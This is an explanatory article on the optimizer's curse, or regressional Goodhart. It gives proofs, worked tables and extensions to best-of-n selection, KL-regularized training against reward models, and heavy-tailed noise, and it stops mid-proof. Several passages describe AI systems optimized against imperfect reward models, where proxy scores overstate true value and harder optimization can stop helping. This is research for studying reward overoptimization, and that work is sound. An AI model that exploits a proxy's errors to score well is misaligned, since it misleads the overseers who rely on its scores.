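# The optimizer's curse: why optimizing a proxy with zero-mean noise gives a biased result

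## Why zero-mean noise stops averaging zero after selection

The optimizer's curse is the tendency for an option's estimated value to be too high when someone chooses that option because it has the best of several noisy estimates. This happens even if the estimates are right on average. The effect turns up in auctions, capital budgeting, hiring and early-stage medical research, and it matters for AI systems that developers train against an imperfect score. Smith and Winkler (2006) named it in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They studied it in decision analysis, where an analyst estimates the value of each alternative and recommends the one with the highest estimate. The recommended alternative then tends to fall short of its estimate, which they attribute to selection because it happens even when the estimates are unbiased.

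### A jar of coins

Suppose five people each estimate the value of a jar that holds $8 in coins. They say $5, $7, $8, $9 and $11. The average is exactly $8, so their errors average zero. But if the jar goes to the person with the highest estimate, the winning estimate is $11, which is $3 too high. This can happen even if nobody in the group tends to overestimate. With another jar, someone else will win, and it will usually be someone who overestimated that jar's value.

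The same situation in symbols has three parts. The true objective, V, is what the chooser actually wants and cannot read off directly when choosing. The proxy, U, is the score that the chooser sees and optimizes. The noise, X, is the proxy's error, so that

U = V + X.

The proxy is conditionally unbiased if, for options of any given true value, the noise averages zero. The usual notation is E[X | V] = 0, or equivalently E[U | V] = V, where E means the average and the bar means "given". In the jar example, V is $8 for every bidder and the five values of X are −3, −1, 0, 1 and 3.

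Expected disappointment is the average of U minus V for the chosen option, which is the average noise of the winner. Regret is the true value of the best available option minus the true value of the chosen one. A choice can disappoint without any regret. In the jar example, every "option" is worth $8, so nothing better was available, but the winner is still worth $3 less than its estimate.

Bazerman and Samuelson (1983), in *I Won the Auction but Don't Want the Prize*, ran sealed-bid auctions of this kind with 419 MBA students at Boston University. The students bid on lots of pennies, nickels and paper clips, each worth $8.00, unknown to them. Their estimates were biased low, averaging $5.13, which should have protected the winners. Even so, the average winning bid over 48 auctions was $10.01, a loss of $2.01. If the lots had been worth the average estimate, the loss would have been $4.88.

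The error in an option named in advance, such as "the third bidder's estimate", averages zero. The error in "the highest estimate" does not, because that phrase can refer to a different option each time, and the errors help determine which one. People who know some probability theory often find this result suspicious. A commenter on *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post by the statistician Andrew Gelman, reported being confused for a long time because the effect seemed to break the rule that averages of conditional averages give back the overall average, though it doesn't.

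### From oil leases to the optimizer's curse

Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, described the effect in 1971. They were trying to explain why oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico had earned so little since 1950, less by their account than a credit union would have paid. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) restates and formally models their hypothesis that a company tends to win the tracts it has overvalued and lose the ones it has undervalued. Its estimates can therefore be correct on average across all the tracts it bids for but too high on average across the tracts it wins. The model supports the hypothesis and extends it well beyond oil.

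Economists call this the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) distinguishes two versions. In the harsher one, the winner pays more than the prize is worth. In the milder one, the prize is worth less than the winner estimated, which can happen even when the purchase makes a profit. The optimizer's curse generalizes the milder version. Evidence from the Gulf leases also supports that version better. Thaler reports one study of 1,223 leases that found an average loss of $192,128 per lease, and another that found profits under different assumptions about prices and discount rates. The second study also found that 12 of 18 major bidders would have earned more by bidding lower.

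This bias can arise without an auction. Brown pointed out in 1974 that a firm that considers many investment projects and accepts a few will see revenues fall short of projections, even if the projections are unbiased across the full list. In 1984, Harrison and March extended the point to any decision with great uncertainty or many alternatives, and called the gap between outcome and estimate "postdecision surprise". Smith and Winkler named the
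effect "the optimizer's curse" in 2006, analyzed it more generally and presented a Bayesian correction. Gelman, with Rogard and Lu, independently reached a related result, published in 2007, for a decision tree with many small either-or choices. An analyst who takes the higher estimate at every branch and averages them will overstate the value of the whole tree. Averaging over more branches does not help, because each term is biased upward.

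### The proof when the optimizer finds the exact maximum

Take any number of options with fixed true values and a conditionally unbiased proxy. Let c be the chosen option, the one with the highest score, and let b be the option that is truly best. Nobody needs to know which one b is. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives the argument in a few lines (he uses the word "regret" for what is here disappointment):

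1. Option c has the highest score, so U(c) ≥ U(b).
2. Option b has the highest true value, so V(b) ≥ V(c).
3. Subtracting the smaller true value from the larger score gives at least as much as subtracting the larger true value from the smaller score: U(c) − V(c) ≥ U(b) − V(b).
4. The right-hand side is the noise of option b. The true values alone settle which option b is, so the noise has had no influence on the matter, and X(b) averages zero.

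The average of U(c) − V(c) is therefore at least zero. The same reasoning shows that the expected maximum of the scores is at least the largest true value, which is at least the true value of whatever option was chosen.

The inequality is usually strict, and a little rearrangement shows when. Expected disappointment equals the sum of two averages:

E[U(c) − V(c)] = E[U(c) − U(b)] + E[V(b) − V(c)].

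The first term on the right is the margin by which the winning score beats the score of the truly best option. The second is expected regret. Neither can be negative, so expected disappointment is strictly positive if there is any chance that noise lifts another option's score above that of the truly best one. For a conditionally unbiased proxy, expected regret therefore cannot exceed expected disappointment.

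*A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (2026) studies the first of these terms, which it calls the "selection premium", for comparisons among several running totals. It proves that the premium is never negative, is largest when all the options are tied, and vanishes when one option is decisively ahead. The last result is intuitive, because when one option is that far ahead, no plausible error would change which one is selected.

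The proof does not assume that the errors are independent or equally large, but correlation between them changes the size of the effect and in one case removes it. Ben-Haim reprints an example from Smith and Winkler in which two options have the same true value, and each score is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one score is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser picks an option with such a score. If the errors always agree, both scores are too high half the time and too low half the time, so the winner's error averages zero. An error that all options share, such as a wrong figure for the oil in a field when the question is how to develop that field, may move every score by the same amount and so not affect which option wins.

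### The proof when the optimizer is only roughly right

Few procedures examine every option and take the exact maximum, but the curse also holds for less strict selection, provided that a higher score never makes selection less likely. For example, a committee may shortlist everyone above a cut-off, a buyer may lean toward the better-reviewed product without always taking the top one, and training may gradually shift an AI model toward outputs that score well.

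Let w(U) be the weight that the procedure gives to an option with score U, relative to other options, and suppose that w never falls as U rises. A cut-off gives a weight of zero below some score and one above it. Best-of-n, another common procedure, draws n options, scores them with the proxy, and keeps the one with the highest score. If the draws come independently from the same source, an option's weight is the chance that the other n − 1 options all score lower, which rises with its own score. Choosing at random gives every option the same weight. A procedure's optimization pressure is how strongly it favors high scores, and in best-of-n this pressure grows with n.

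Now look only at options with one particular true value v. Their scores are v + X. Compare the weight of such an option with w(v), the weight it would have had without any error. If X is positive, the option's weight is at least w(v). If X is negative, its weight is at most w(v). In both cases the product

[w(v + X) − w(v)] × X

is zero or positive. Averaging this product over the noise, and using the fact that X averages zero among options of true value v, leaves

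E[w(v + X) × X | V = v] ≥ 0.

This holds at every v, so it holds for all options together. With the weights scaled to average one, E[w(U) × X] is the average noise among the selected options. Since X averages zero before selection, this average is also the covariance between the weight and the noise, which measures how much the two rise together. It is strictly positive whenever the noise sometimes changes an option's chance of selection.

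Every jar on a table holds $10, and each label is equally likely to be $2 too high or $2 too low. A buyer picks high-labeled jars three times as often as low-labeled ones, so the labels on the chosen jars are too high by an average of (3 × 2 − 1 × 2) / 4, or $1. This average error would be $2 if the buyer picked only high-labeled jars, and zero if the buyer ignored the labels.

The buyer did not have to look for labels with large errors, or even know that the labels were noisy, because selecting for high U favors everything that raises U, including noise.

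When selection favors low estimates, the selected estimates tend to be too low. *The Winner's Curse and Cost Estimation Bias in Pioneer Projects* uses this to help explain cost overruns on "first of a kind" industrial projects. Under certain monotonicity conditions, an unbiased method of estimating costs will, on average, underestimate the costs of the projects that go ahead, because firms use the estimates to choose those projects. The argument deliberately leaves out any incentive to lowball. Overruns on finished projects alone are therefore weak evidence that the estimators were dishonest or even that their method was bad.

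### Two meanings of "unbiased"

Both proofs rely on E[X | V] = 0. It would not be enough for the noise to average zero over all options. The difference matters in practice because "unbiased" can refer to either condition, so the two are easy to confuse.

A conditionally unbiased proxy is right on average for options of a given true value: E[U | V] = V. A calibrated proxy is right on average for options of a given score: E[V | U] = U. Suppose that half of all options are worth 4 and half are worth 6, and that the noise is −1 or +1 with equal chances. Four cases are then equally likely:

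| True value V | Noise X | Proxy U | Average V among options with that score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | +1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | −1 | 5 | 5 |
| 6 | +1 | 7 | 6 |

Among options with the same true value, the proxy is right on average. Options worth 4 have an average score of 4, and options worth 6 have an average score of 6. But the proxy is wrong for the highest and lowest scores, since an option that scores 7 is worth 6 and one that scores 3 is worth 4. Anyone who selects an option that scores 7 therefore always gets 1 less than its score.

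Replacing each score with the figure in the last column removes the disappointment. Options that now score 6 have a true value of 6, and options that now score 5 have a true value of 5 on average. But the new scores are no longer unbiased in the first sense, since options worth 4 now score 4.5 on average and options worth 6 score 5.5. Their errors still average zero over the whole set but not at a given true value, so neither proof applies to them. The order of the options doesn't change in this example, so the chooser picks the same option as before but now expects the right amount from it.

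Only a perfect proxy can be both conditionally unbiased (E[U | V] = V) and calibrated (E[V | U] = U). The first condition makes the average of UV equal the average of V², and the second makes it equal the average of U². The average of (U − V)² is the average of U² plus the average of V² minus twice the average of UV, so it must be zero, and U and V must be the same (assuming that these averages are finite). A noisy proxy can therefore be conditionally unbiased or calibrated, but not both, and the optimizer's curse affects the conditionally unbiased kind.

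Smith and Winkler say it is sensible to condition on the estimates because the decision maker knows them, but not the true values, at the moment of choice (a commenter quotes the passage below Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It*). With several options, calibration has to hold given all of their scores together. Most measuring instruments and statistical procedures are instead designed to be unbiased given the true value, because a designer can check this against items of known value. Turning unbiased estimates into calibrated ones requires a prior, which in the example is the knowledge that options are worth 4 or 6, equally often each.

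### Fixed noise and fresh noise

The proofs treat all noise alike, but someone who wants to find the error afterwards has to ask whether it would be the same on a second scoring. Fresh noise is drawn anew each time an option is scored, while fixed noise stays the same. A person who counts coins in a hurry produces fresh noise, because they will miscount differently on each attempt. An example of fixed noise is the error from a jar's thick glass base, which makes the jar look fuller than it is every time anyone looks at it.

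Averaging repeated scores therefore reduces only the error that changes with each scoring. If the chooser scores each option a hundred times, these fresh errors nearly cancel, and each average is close to the option's true value plus its fixed error. Choosing the highest average still favors options whose fixed error is positive.

Scoring only the winner again takes less work. The fresh error in the second score played no part in the selection, so it averages zero, and the score tends to drop by about the amount of fresh error that selection favored in the first. The fixed error is the same in both scores, so rescoring doesn't remove it. If the same instrument gives a similar score the second time, the score may be accurate, or both scores may contain the same fixed error.

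Much of the noise in decision analysis is fixed, meaning that it stays the same when the analysis is repeated. Smith and Winkler define the true value of an alternative as what an analysis with unlimited time, money and computing would find, and contrast it with the result of, say, a $50,000 consulting study. Rerunning the consultants' spreadsheet will return the same figure. Most reward models, which developers train on preference data to score another model's outputs, also return the same score, error included, when given the same output and settings. For noise like this, "averages zero" refers to an average over many options of equal true value, or over the many studies that the analyst could have carried out, not over repeated scorings of one option.

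### A disappointing choice can still be a good one

The theorem describes the gap between a score and a true value and does not rank ways of choosing. Gelman says explicitly that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and does not prove that the decision was bad. Thaler, drawing on Harrison and March's argument, gives the example of a university department hiring an assistant professor. The more candidates the department interviews, the better its hire will be, but the more likely the hire is to fall short of the department's expectations.

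Smith and Winkler's 2007 *Correction* to their original paper includes an example that shows both facts. Three options have true values of −1, 0 and +1, and the noise has a standard deviation of 1. Choosing the highest score finds the best option 73% of the time, and the expected disappointment is 0.54. Even if every wrong choice were the worst option, the chosen option would be worth 0.46 on average, compared with zero for a random pick. This advantage holds generally when the errors are independent and have the same distribution for every option, because a better option is then at least as likely to get the highest score as a worse one.

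When some options are much noisier than others, the advantage can vanish. Another commenter on Muehlhauser's post describes ten boxes of gold coins, each labeled with an estimate of its contents. One box holds 50 coins and is labeled accurately. The other nine hold 45 each, and the commenter altered each of their labels by the difference between two rolls of a twenty-sided die. In the trial he ran, the highest label read 60. Someone who took that box would get 45 coins, which is 15 fewer than the label promised (the disappointment) and 5 fewer than the best box held (the regret). With those dice, the 50-coin box has the highest label only about one time in twenty, so picking a box at random, which finds it one time in ten, does better on average than trusting the labels.

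In writing on AI alignment the effect usually goes by another name. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, list four ways in which optimizing a measure can defeat its purpose, and they call the simplest "regressional Goodhart": selecting for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), a summary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, states the model as U = V + X, with V predictably smaller than U when U is large. (Eliezer Yudkowsky's related term "Goodhart's curse" concerns an AI that pursues a proxy for human values.)

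It is debatable whether the effect should carry Goodhart's name. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 about statistical regularities that collapse once someone uses them for control, and Manheim and Garrabrant define their subject as this kind of collapse. *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that in the noise model the regularity between U and V still holds among the selected options, and suggests either dropping the regressional type from the list or widening the definition. The objection seems right, though limited. If selection leaves the relation between score and value unchanged, someone who knows that relation can predict the shortfall in advance. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* similarly describes the simple case with normally distributed errors, where selecting harder on the proxy keeps increasing the true objective, but by less than selecting on the objective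 itself would. It calls the proxy "inefficient, but it's not doomed", though it later describes this account as a little too rosy.

Manheim and Garrabrant also write that the regressional effect "cannot be avoided" with any inexact metric. This is correct for their model, a goal plus independent normal noise. But if it means that high scores must overstate true values, it is too strong a claim about every inexact metric, because the recalibrated scores in the table above are inexact and do not overstate true values on average. Recalibration cannot restore the information that the noise destroyed. Two options that both score 5 may be worth 4 and 6, and no relabeling of the scores will show which is worth more.

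## How large the bias is

How far a winning score overstates the true value depends mostly on how large the noise is compared with the real differences between options, and on how many options there are. In Smith and Winkler's simplest example, three options each have a true value of zero, and their scores contain independent noise from a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation, or typical error, of 1. The highest of the three scores averages 0.85, and since every option is worth zero, the expected disappointment is also 0.85. The bias grows in proportion to the noise, so if the standard deviation were $1 million, the winner would look $850,000 better than it is, on average.

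Expected disappointment grows with the number of options, but more and more slowly. In the same example, which Ben-Haim reprints, it is 0.56 with two options, 1.03 with four and 1.54 with ten.

### Gaps between the true values

Disappointment shrinks as the true values move apart. Smith and Winkler tabulate it for different separations, Δ, between the true values of neighboring options, keeping the noise at a standard deviation of 1. The earlier example, with true values of −1, 0 and +1, is the case Δ = 1. The disappointment figures below come from their 2007 correction, because a simulation error made the figures in the 2006 paper too low. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures. The last column adds the expected regret for the same set-up.

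| Separation Δ | Chance that the best option wins | Expected disappointment | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 | 0.27 |
| 1.0 | 73% | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| 2.0 | 92% | 0.21 | 0.16 |

The bias shrinks slowly as the separation grows. At a separation of 0.4 it has barely changed, even though the best option wins half the time. At 2.0, where each gap is twice the typical error, the winning score is still 0.21 too high on average.

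### Best-of-n with normal noise

In best-of-n, the options come from a population whose true values also vary. Suppose that V is normal with mean μ, that X is normal with mean zero, and that the two are independent. Write Var for the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, and let s be the share of the proxy's variance that comes from the true objective:

s = Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

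It helps to start with a single option and ask what its score reveals about its true value.

1. The covariance of V with U is Var(V), because U is V plus noise that is unrelated to V.
2. The covariance of sU with U is s × Var(U), which is also Var(V).
3. The difference V − sU therefore has zero covariance with U. For normal variables like these, zero covariance means independence, so V − sU has the same average at every score, namely μ − sμ.

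Adding back sU gives the average true value of an option with score u:

E[V | U = u] = μ + s(u − μ).

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, call this the regressional Goodhart identity, writing X for the true objective and Z for the noise. If the true values average zero and have the same variance as the noise, an option that scores 3 is worth 1.5 on average. They also prove that the formula holds approximately when V is normal and the noise is not, as long as the noise stays within a narrow range.

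Best-of-n looks only at scores, so a winner with score u is worth the same on average as any other option with that score. Let m(n) be the average of the highest of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Compared with a random pick, the winner's proxy score is then higher by

m(n) × √(Var(V) + Var(X)).

A share s of this gain is a real gain in V. The remaining share, 1 − s, is noise, and this part of the gain is the expected disappointment.

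Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, derive the same split for AI systems that rewrite their own instructions and keep the version with the best test score. They point out that it is the same as the breeder's equation from genetics. When a breeder selects the heaviest animals, the offspring are heavier than average but lighter than their parents, because part of the parents' weight was not heritable.

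The remaining quantity is m(n), the average of the highest of n standard normal draws. Far from the center, the chance that a draw exceeds a height z falls roughly as exp(−z²/2). The highest of n draws tends to lie near the height that one draw in n exceeds, and setting exp(−z²/2) equal to 1/n gives z = √(2 ln n). This formula describes the growth of m(n) well but overestimates its value. Hu and Tang warn against using it for small n. With four options, it gives 1.67 instead of the correct 1.03. Chen and Tyler (1999) offer a better approximation, the height below which a draw falls with probability 0.5264^(1/n). For 100 and 10,000 options, it is within 1% of the exact value.

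The table takes V and X to have a variance of 1 each, so that half of every gain in the score is noise.

| Options n | m(n) | √(2 ln n) | Gain in U | Gain in V | Noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.85 | 1.48 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.15 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 3.03 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 4.29 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

Picking the best-scoring of 100 options gives a score about 3.5 above average and a true value about 1.8 above average. Searching 10,000 options takes a hundred times as many evaluations and raises the true gain by only about 50%. The noise in the selected option's score grows by the same proportion, so the fraction of the gain that is real does not change with the number of options. This result depends on the distributions being normal, and it can fail badly when the noise has heavier tails.

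The gain splits between true value and noise in proportion to their variances, not their standard deviations. If the noise has twice the standard deviation of the true values, it has four times the variance and makes up 80% of the gain. The highest-scoring of 100 options would then score 5.6 above average but be worth only 1.1 more than average.

### Soft optimization

Training an AI model usually makes high-scoring outputs more likely and low-scoring ones less likely, rather than picking out a single best output. An idealized version multiplies each option's probability by exp(bU), where U is the option's score and b sets the optimization pressure, then rescales the results to add up to one. At b = 0 the probabilities don't change. At b = 1 each extra point of score multiplies an option's probability by about 2.7 before rescaling.

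This weighting matters because it is the exact solution to a common training problem, maximizing the average score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is 1/b times the KL divergence, which measures how far the new distribution of outputs has moved from the old one. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026) proves this by rewriting the objective as a constant minus 1/b times a second KL divergence, between the candidate distribution and the reweighted distribution. A KL divergence is zero when two distributions match and positive otherwise, so the reweighted distribution is the only maximizer.

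With independent normal V and X, the effect on each is easy to work out:

1. Since U = V + X, the weight exp(bU) is the product of exp(bV) and exp(bX). Reweighting by U therefore reweights V and X separately, and they remain independent.
2. Multiplying a normal distribution by exp(bV) and rescaling moves its mean up by b × Var(V) and leaves its variance unchanged. (Completing the square in the exponent shows this.)
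3. The same step applied to the noise moves its mean from zero to b × Var(X).

The average score therefore rises by b × (Var(V) + Var(X)), and the true objective gets the same share s of that rise as in best-of-n. These results do not require normality when the pressure is light. As b increases, the average of any quantity under this reweighting changes at a rate equal to its covariance with the score, a fact that *Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (2025) uses in a more general setting. For V, that covariance starts at Var(V), provided that the noise is independent of V.

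The KL divergence connects b to a cost that developers can measure. When a normal distribution with variance Var(U) moves up by b × Var(U) without changing shape, the KL divergence is b² × Var(U) / 2. Solving for b and substituting gives

gain in V = Var(V) × √(2 KL) / √(Var(V) + Var(X)).

The true gain grows with the square root of the KL divergence, so doubling the gain takes four times the divergence. The formula is the best-of-n formula with √(2 KL) in place of m(n). For best-of-n, the KL divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n, or 3.6 for 100 options. Soft optimization with the same divergence raises V by 1.9 in the equal-variance example, slightly more than the 1.8 from best-of-100. Both figures are for idealized procedures, and in experiments by Gao and colleagues, reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The divergence formula for best-of-n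 also assumes that ties are negligible. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) gives examples with a limited set of possible outputs in which the actual divergence levels off for long stretches while the formula's value keeps rising.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove that when true values are normally distributed, no procedure can raise the average of V by more than the standard deviation of V times √(2 KL), however good its information. They show that the gain is at most KL/t + t × Var(V)/2 for every positive number t, then choose the t that makes this bound smallest. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, extends the limit to any true objective whose tails are no heavier than a normal distribution's.

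Soft optimization of a perfect proxy reaches this ceiling, while soft optimization of a noisy proxy reaches a fraction √s of it. When the variances are equal, the chooser gets about 71% of the true value that a perfect proxy would give for the same divergence, and the score is twice the true value obtained.

The same ceiling applies to the noise. If X is normal, the expected disappointment from a selection procedure with a given KL divergence is at most the standard deviation of X times √(2 KL). This bound is useful when the procedure is too complicated to analyze. *How much does your data exploration overfit?* (2015) takes a similar approach to data analysis, where an analyst may try many things and report the most striking result. Limiting the information the choice uses limits the bias, even if nobody can describe how the analyst chose.

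### When some options are much noisier than others

So far, the errors have been equally large for every option. When the sizes of the errors differ between options, the option that scores highest on the proxy can be worse than a random pick, as with the ten boxes of gold coins, and the loss can be much larger than in that example.

Suppose that five options are each worth 10 and are scored with normal noise of standard deviation 2, while five others are each worth −20 and are scored with normal noise of standard deviation 100. All ten scores are unbiased. The best score among the good options is usually close to 12. A bad option's score has to be about 32 points too high to beat that, which is about a third of its standard deviation and happens about 37% of the time. The chance that at least one of the five bad options does so is about 1 − 0.63⁵, or 90%.

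One of the bad options therefore wins about nine times in ten. The winner's true value averages about −17, while an option picked at random would average −5. The winning score averages about 99, so expected disappointment is about 116. Without the five bad options, the winner would be worth 10 and its score would average only about 2.3 too high.

Adding just one bad option to the five good ones lowers the winner's average true value from 10 to about −1. The identity above explains the drop. A score of 99 is strong evidence of a high value when an option's errors are small and weak evidence when they are 100, but ranking by the raw score treats the two cases alike.

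### Shared noise, narrow fields and minimum standards

An error that moves every score equally cannot change which option wins, so only the noise specific to each option contributes to expected disappointment. If three quarters of the noise variance is shared, the specific part has half the standard deviation of the total noise, and the expected disappointment in Smith and Winkler's example drops from 0.85 to about 0.42.

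Hu and Tang separate the two parts in the same way. Their system measures each new set of instructions by its improvement over the current set, so an error in the current set's score carries over to every candidate. In their experiments, 44% to 60% of the noise variance was specific to individual candidates. The rest was shared, which would cut the disappointment among equally good candidates by roughly a quarter to a third compared with fully independent noise.

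An error shared by all the options cancels when they are compared, but it still makes the winning score wrong in any given case. A shared error of +3 leaves the ranking unchanged but makes every score 3 too high, including the winner's. An error cancels only if it affects all the options equally. A wrong oil price forecast may hardly matter when a company chooses between two oil fields of similar size, but it can change the decision between an oil field and a wind farm.

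A narrow field of options makes the bias worse. Var(V) in the formulas is the variance among the options being compared, which may be much smaller than the variance in the wider population. Suppose that applicants' true abilities have a standard deviation of 1, that an interview score has noise of the same size, and that the shortlisted applicants' abilities have a standard deviation of only 0.5. If the abilities on the shortlist are still roughly normal, noise makes up half of the top score's advantage among all applicants but 80% of it among those on the shortlist. The interview is equally accurate for both groups, but the shortlisted applicants differ less in ability.

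A minimum standard can cause the bias even with a single option. Hu and Tang give the example of a proposed change that makes a system worse by one standard deviation of the noise. Its measured effect is right on average. But if the developers adopt the change only when it appears to help, the measurements that lead to adoption are too high by about 1.53 standard deviations on average, so the harmful change appears to help by about half a standard deviation.

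### Disappointment and regret

Disappointment and regret can differ greatly in size. In the example with unequal noise, expected disappointment is about 116 and expected regret is about 27.

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, study companies that test several versions of a product and adopt the one with the best results. They distinguish a third quantity, the gap between the winning estimate and the true value of the best version, which they call the "global" winner's curse. (Their "selective" winner's curse is what is here called disappointment.) Their identity restates the earlier split of expected disappointment, with the global winner's curse in place of the selection premium (the two are equal on average when the estimates are unbiased):

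disappointment = global winner's curse + regret.

In Smith and Winkler's example with a separation of 1.0, the winning score averages 1.22, the best option is worth 1, and the chosen option is worth 0.68 on average. On average, the winning score therefore exceeds the best option's value by 0.22 (the global winner's curse) and the chosen option's value by 0.54 (the disappointment). The difference between the two, 0.32, is the regret from choosing the wrong option. The 2006 paper gave the disappointment as 0.22. Its other wrong figures also match the global winner's curse, so the original simulation probably subtracted the best option's value instead of the chosen option's, which would leave out the regret.

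Whether disappointment or regret matters depends on the decision. Berman and colleagues note that regret depends only on which version the company adopts, not on the estimate attached to it. Lowering every estimate by the same amount would therefore reduce disappointment without affecting regret. But a company deciding whether an improvement is worth the cost of switching needs an accurate estimate, even if it is certain which version is best.

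Expected disappointment and expected regret can both rise while the chosen option improves, so neither is a good guide to how many options to search. In the equal-variance example, going from 100 options to 10,000 raises expected disappointment from 1.8 to 2.7. Expected regret rises from 0.7 to 1.1, because the best option in a larger pool is better and harder to find. But someone who stopped at 100 options to limit disappointment would miss an expected gain of nearly one standard deviation of true value.

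## When optimizing harder stops helping

With normal noise, a fixed share of every gain in the score is a gain in the true objective, so searching more options always helps a little. With other kinds of noise, the true value of the chosen option may level off as optimization pressure increases, or it may rise and then fall. Which of these happens depends mainly on the tail of the noise, meaning how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. The noise's average and the overall correlation between U and V are poor guides to this because they describe all the options, while strong selection chooses from only the few with extreme scores.

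### Two ways to reach a high score

An option can reach a high score t because its true value V and its error X are both fairly large, or because one is extreme and the other is ordinary. Suppose that V and X are independent and that each has a density proportional to exp(−|x|^c), where c = 2 gives a normal distribution and smaller values of c give heavier tails. Their joint density is then proportional to exp(−(|V|^c + |X|^c)), so the combination with the smaller value of |V|^c + |X|^c is more likely.

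- An equal split costs 2 × (t/2)^c.
- One extreme part costs t^c.

A split of a high score into two parts is more likely when the sum of the parts, each raised to the power c, is smaller. For a score of 16 and c = 2, an equal split gives 8² + 8² = 128 and a single extreme part gives 16² = 256, so high scores nearly always contain some of each part. For c = 1/2, the equal split gives about 5.7 and the single extreme part gives 4, so one part usually supplies nearly everything. At the boundary, c = 1, every split gives the same sum. A distribution is heavy-tailed if its tail falls off more slowly than any exponential, which here means c below 1.

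Heavy-tailed noise is harmless if the true value V has an even heavier tail, because a very high score then nearly always comes from an extreme V. If the two tails are identical, V accounts for half of a high score on average. If the noise has the heavier tail, optimizing harder stops helping, because nearly all extreme scores then come from extreme errors.

When the noise has an exactly exponential tail, the average true value V levels off as the score rises. Suppose that V is normal and that the density of large errors falls as exp(−λx). An option with a very high score u has an error of u − V, so its likelihood contains the factor exp(−λ(u − V)), which as a function of V is proportional to exp(λV) for any u. Soft optimization with pressure λ applies the same weight, which raises the average of V by λ × Var(V). If V and the noise both have a variance of 1 and the noise is a two-sided exponential,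 then λ is √2, and the average of V never rises more than about 1.4 above its original mean, however high the score.

### A rare error of 20 points

Suppose V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the score U is exactly right 999 times in 1,000. The rest of the time, it is off by +20 or −20 points with equal probability. The noise is independent of V and averages zero. Its variance is 0.4, so U and V have a correlation of about 0.85. The last column of the table shows the results for normal noise with the same variance, and so the same correlation.

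| Options n | Chance that a +20 error wins | Average V of the chosen option | Average V with normal noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 5% | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| 10,000 | 99% | 1.1 | 3.3 |
| 100,000 | 100% | 2.2 | 3.7 |

A pool of 100 options probably contains no +20 error, in which case choosing by score is the same as choosing by true value. The winner's average V peaks at about 2.5 with roughly 200 options. Larger pools are more likely to contain an option with a +20 error, which outscores every option without one, regardless of true value. With 10,000 options there are about five such errors, and the winner is the best of those five, so its average true value is only 1.1.

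The second rise happens because the options with +20 errors also compete with each other. Their errors are equal, so the one with the highest true value wins. With 100,000 options, about fifty have this error, and the best of them has a true value of about 2.2. But because only one option in 2,000 now has any chance of winning, it takes about 200,000 options to get back to the true value that 200 options gave.

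The scores show the same pattern. An option that scores 3 is almost certainly worth 3, one that scores 20 is almost certainly worth 0, and one that scores 23 is almost certainly worth 3.

The correlation of 0.85 does not predict any of this. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) suggests a rough rule that, when the noise has thick tails and the correlation is ρ, selecting a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. Here that threshold is the top 63%, although V keeps improving until the chooser takes about the top 1 in 200. With normal noise V never stops improving, so no rule that uses only the correlation could be right for both columns of the table.

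A trial with too few options would also miss the problem. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, prove that if two proxies differ only in how they treat the top fraction δ of scores, the average V from best-of-n can differ by at most n × δ times the range of V. A fault confined to the top δ of scores therefore barely changes the average V until n approaches 1/δ, which is 2,000 in this example. They conclude that no finite pool of options can show that V will keep rising once n exceeds the size of the pool.

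### Selecting for ever higher scores

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves what happens to V when the chooser keeps only options that score at least t, as t grows without limit. Both its theorems about this procedure assume that V and X are independent and that V has a finite mean.

In the heavy-tailed theorem, the average V of the selected options returns to the average over all options. It has two further conditions:

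- The noise is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If two independent errors have a very large sum, it is almost always because one of them is very large.
- The tail of V is lighter than the tail of X by more than a linear factor. For some p above 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero.

The proof divides the possible true values into four regions. Very low values of V are already rare, and selection makes them rarer. For ordinary values of V, the tail of the noise is so flat that V barely affects the chance of passing. If the chance of an error above t falls as 1/t³, for example, an option worth 2 is only 0.6% more likely to reach a score of 1,000 than an option worth 0. A moderately high V would also need a moderately large error to pass, and under heavy tails that combination is much less likely than a single extreme error. V is hardly ever high enough to reach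 t with almost no error, because its tail is too light. Only the ordinary values matter in the limit, and selection hardly changes their distribution.

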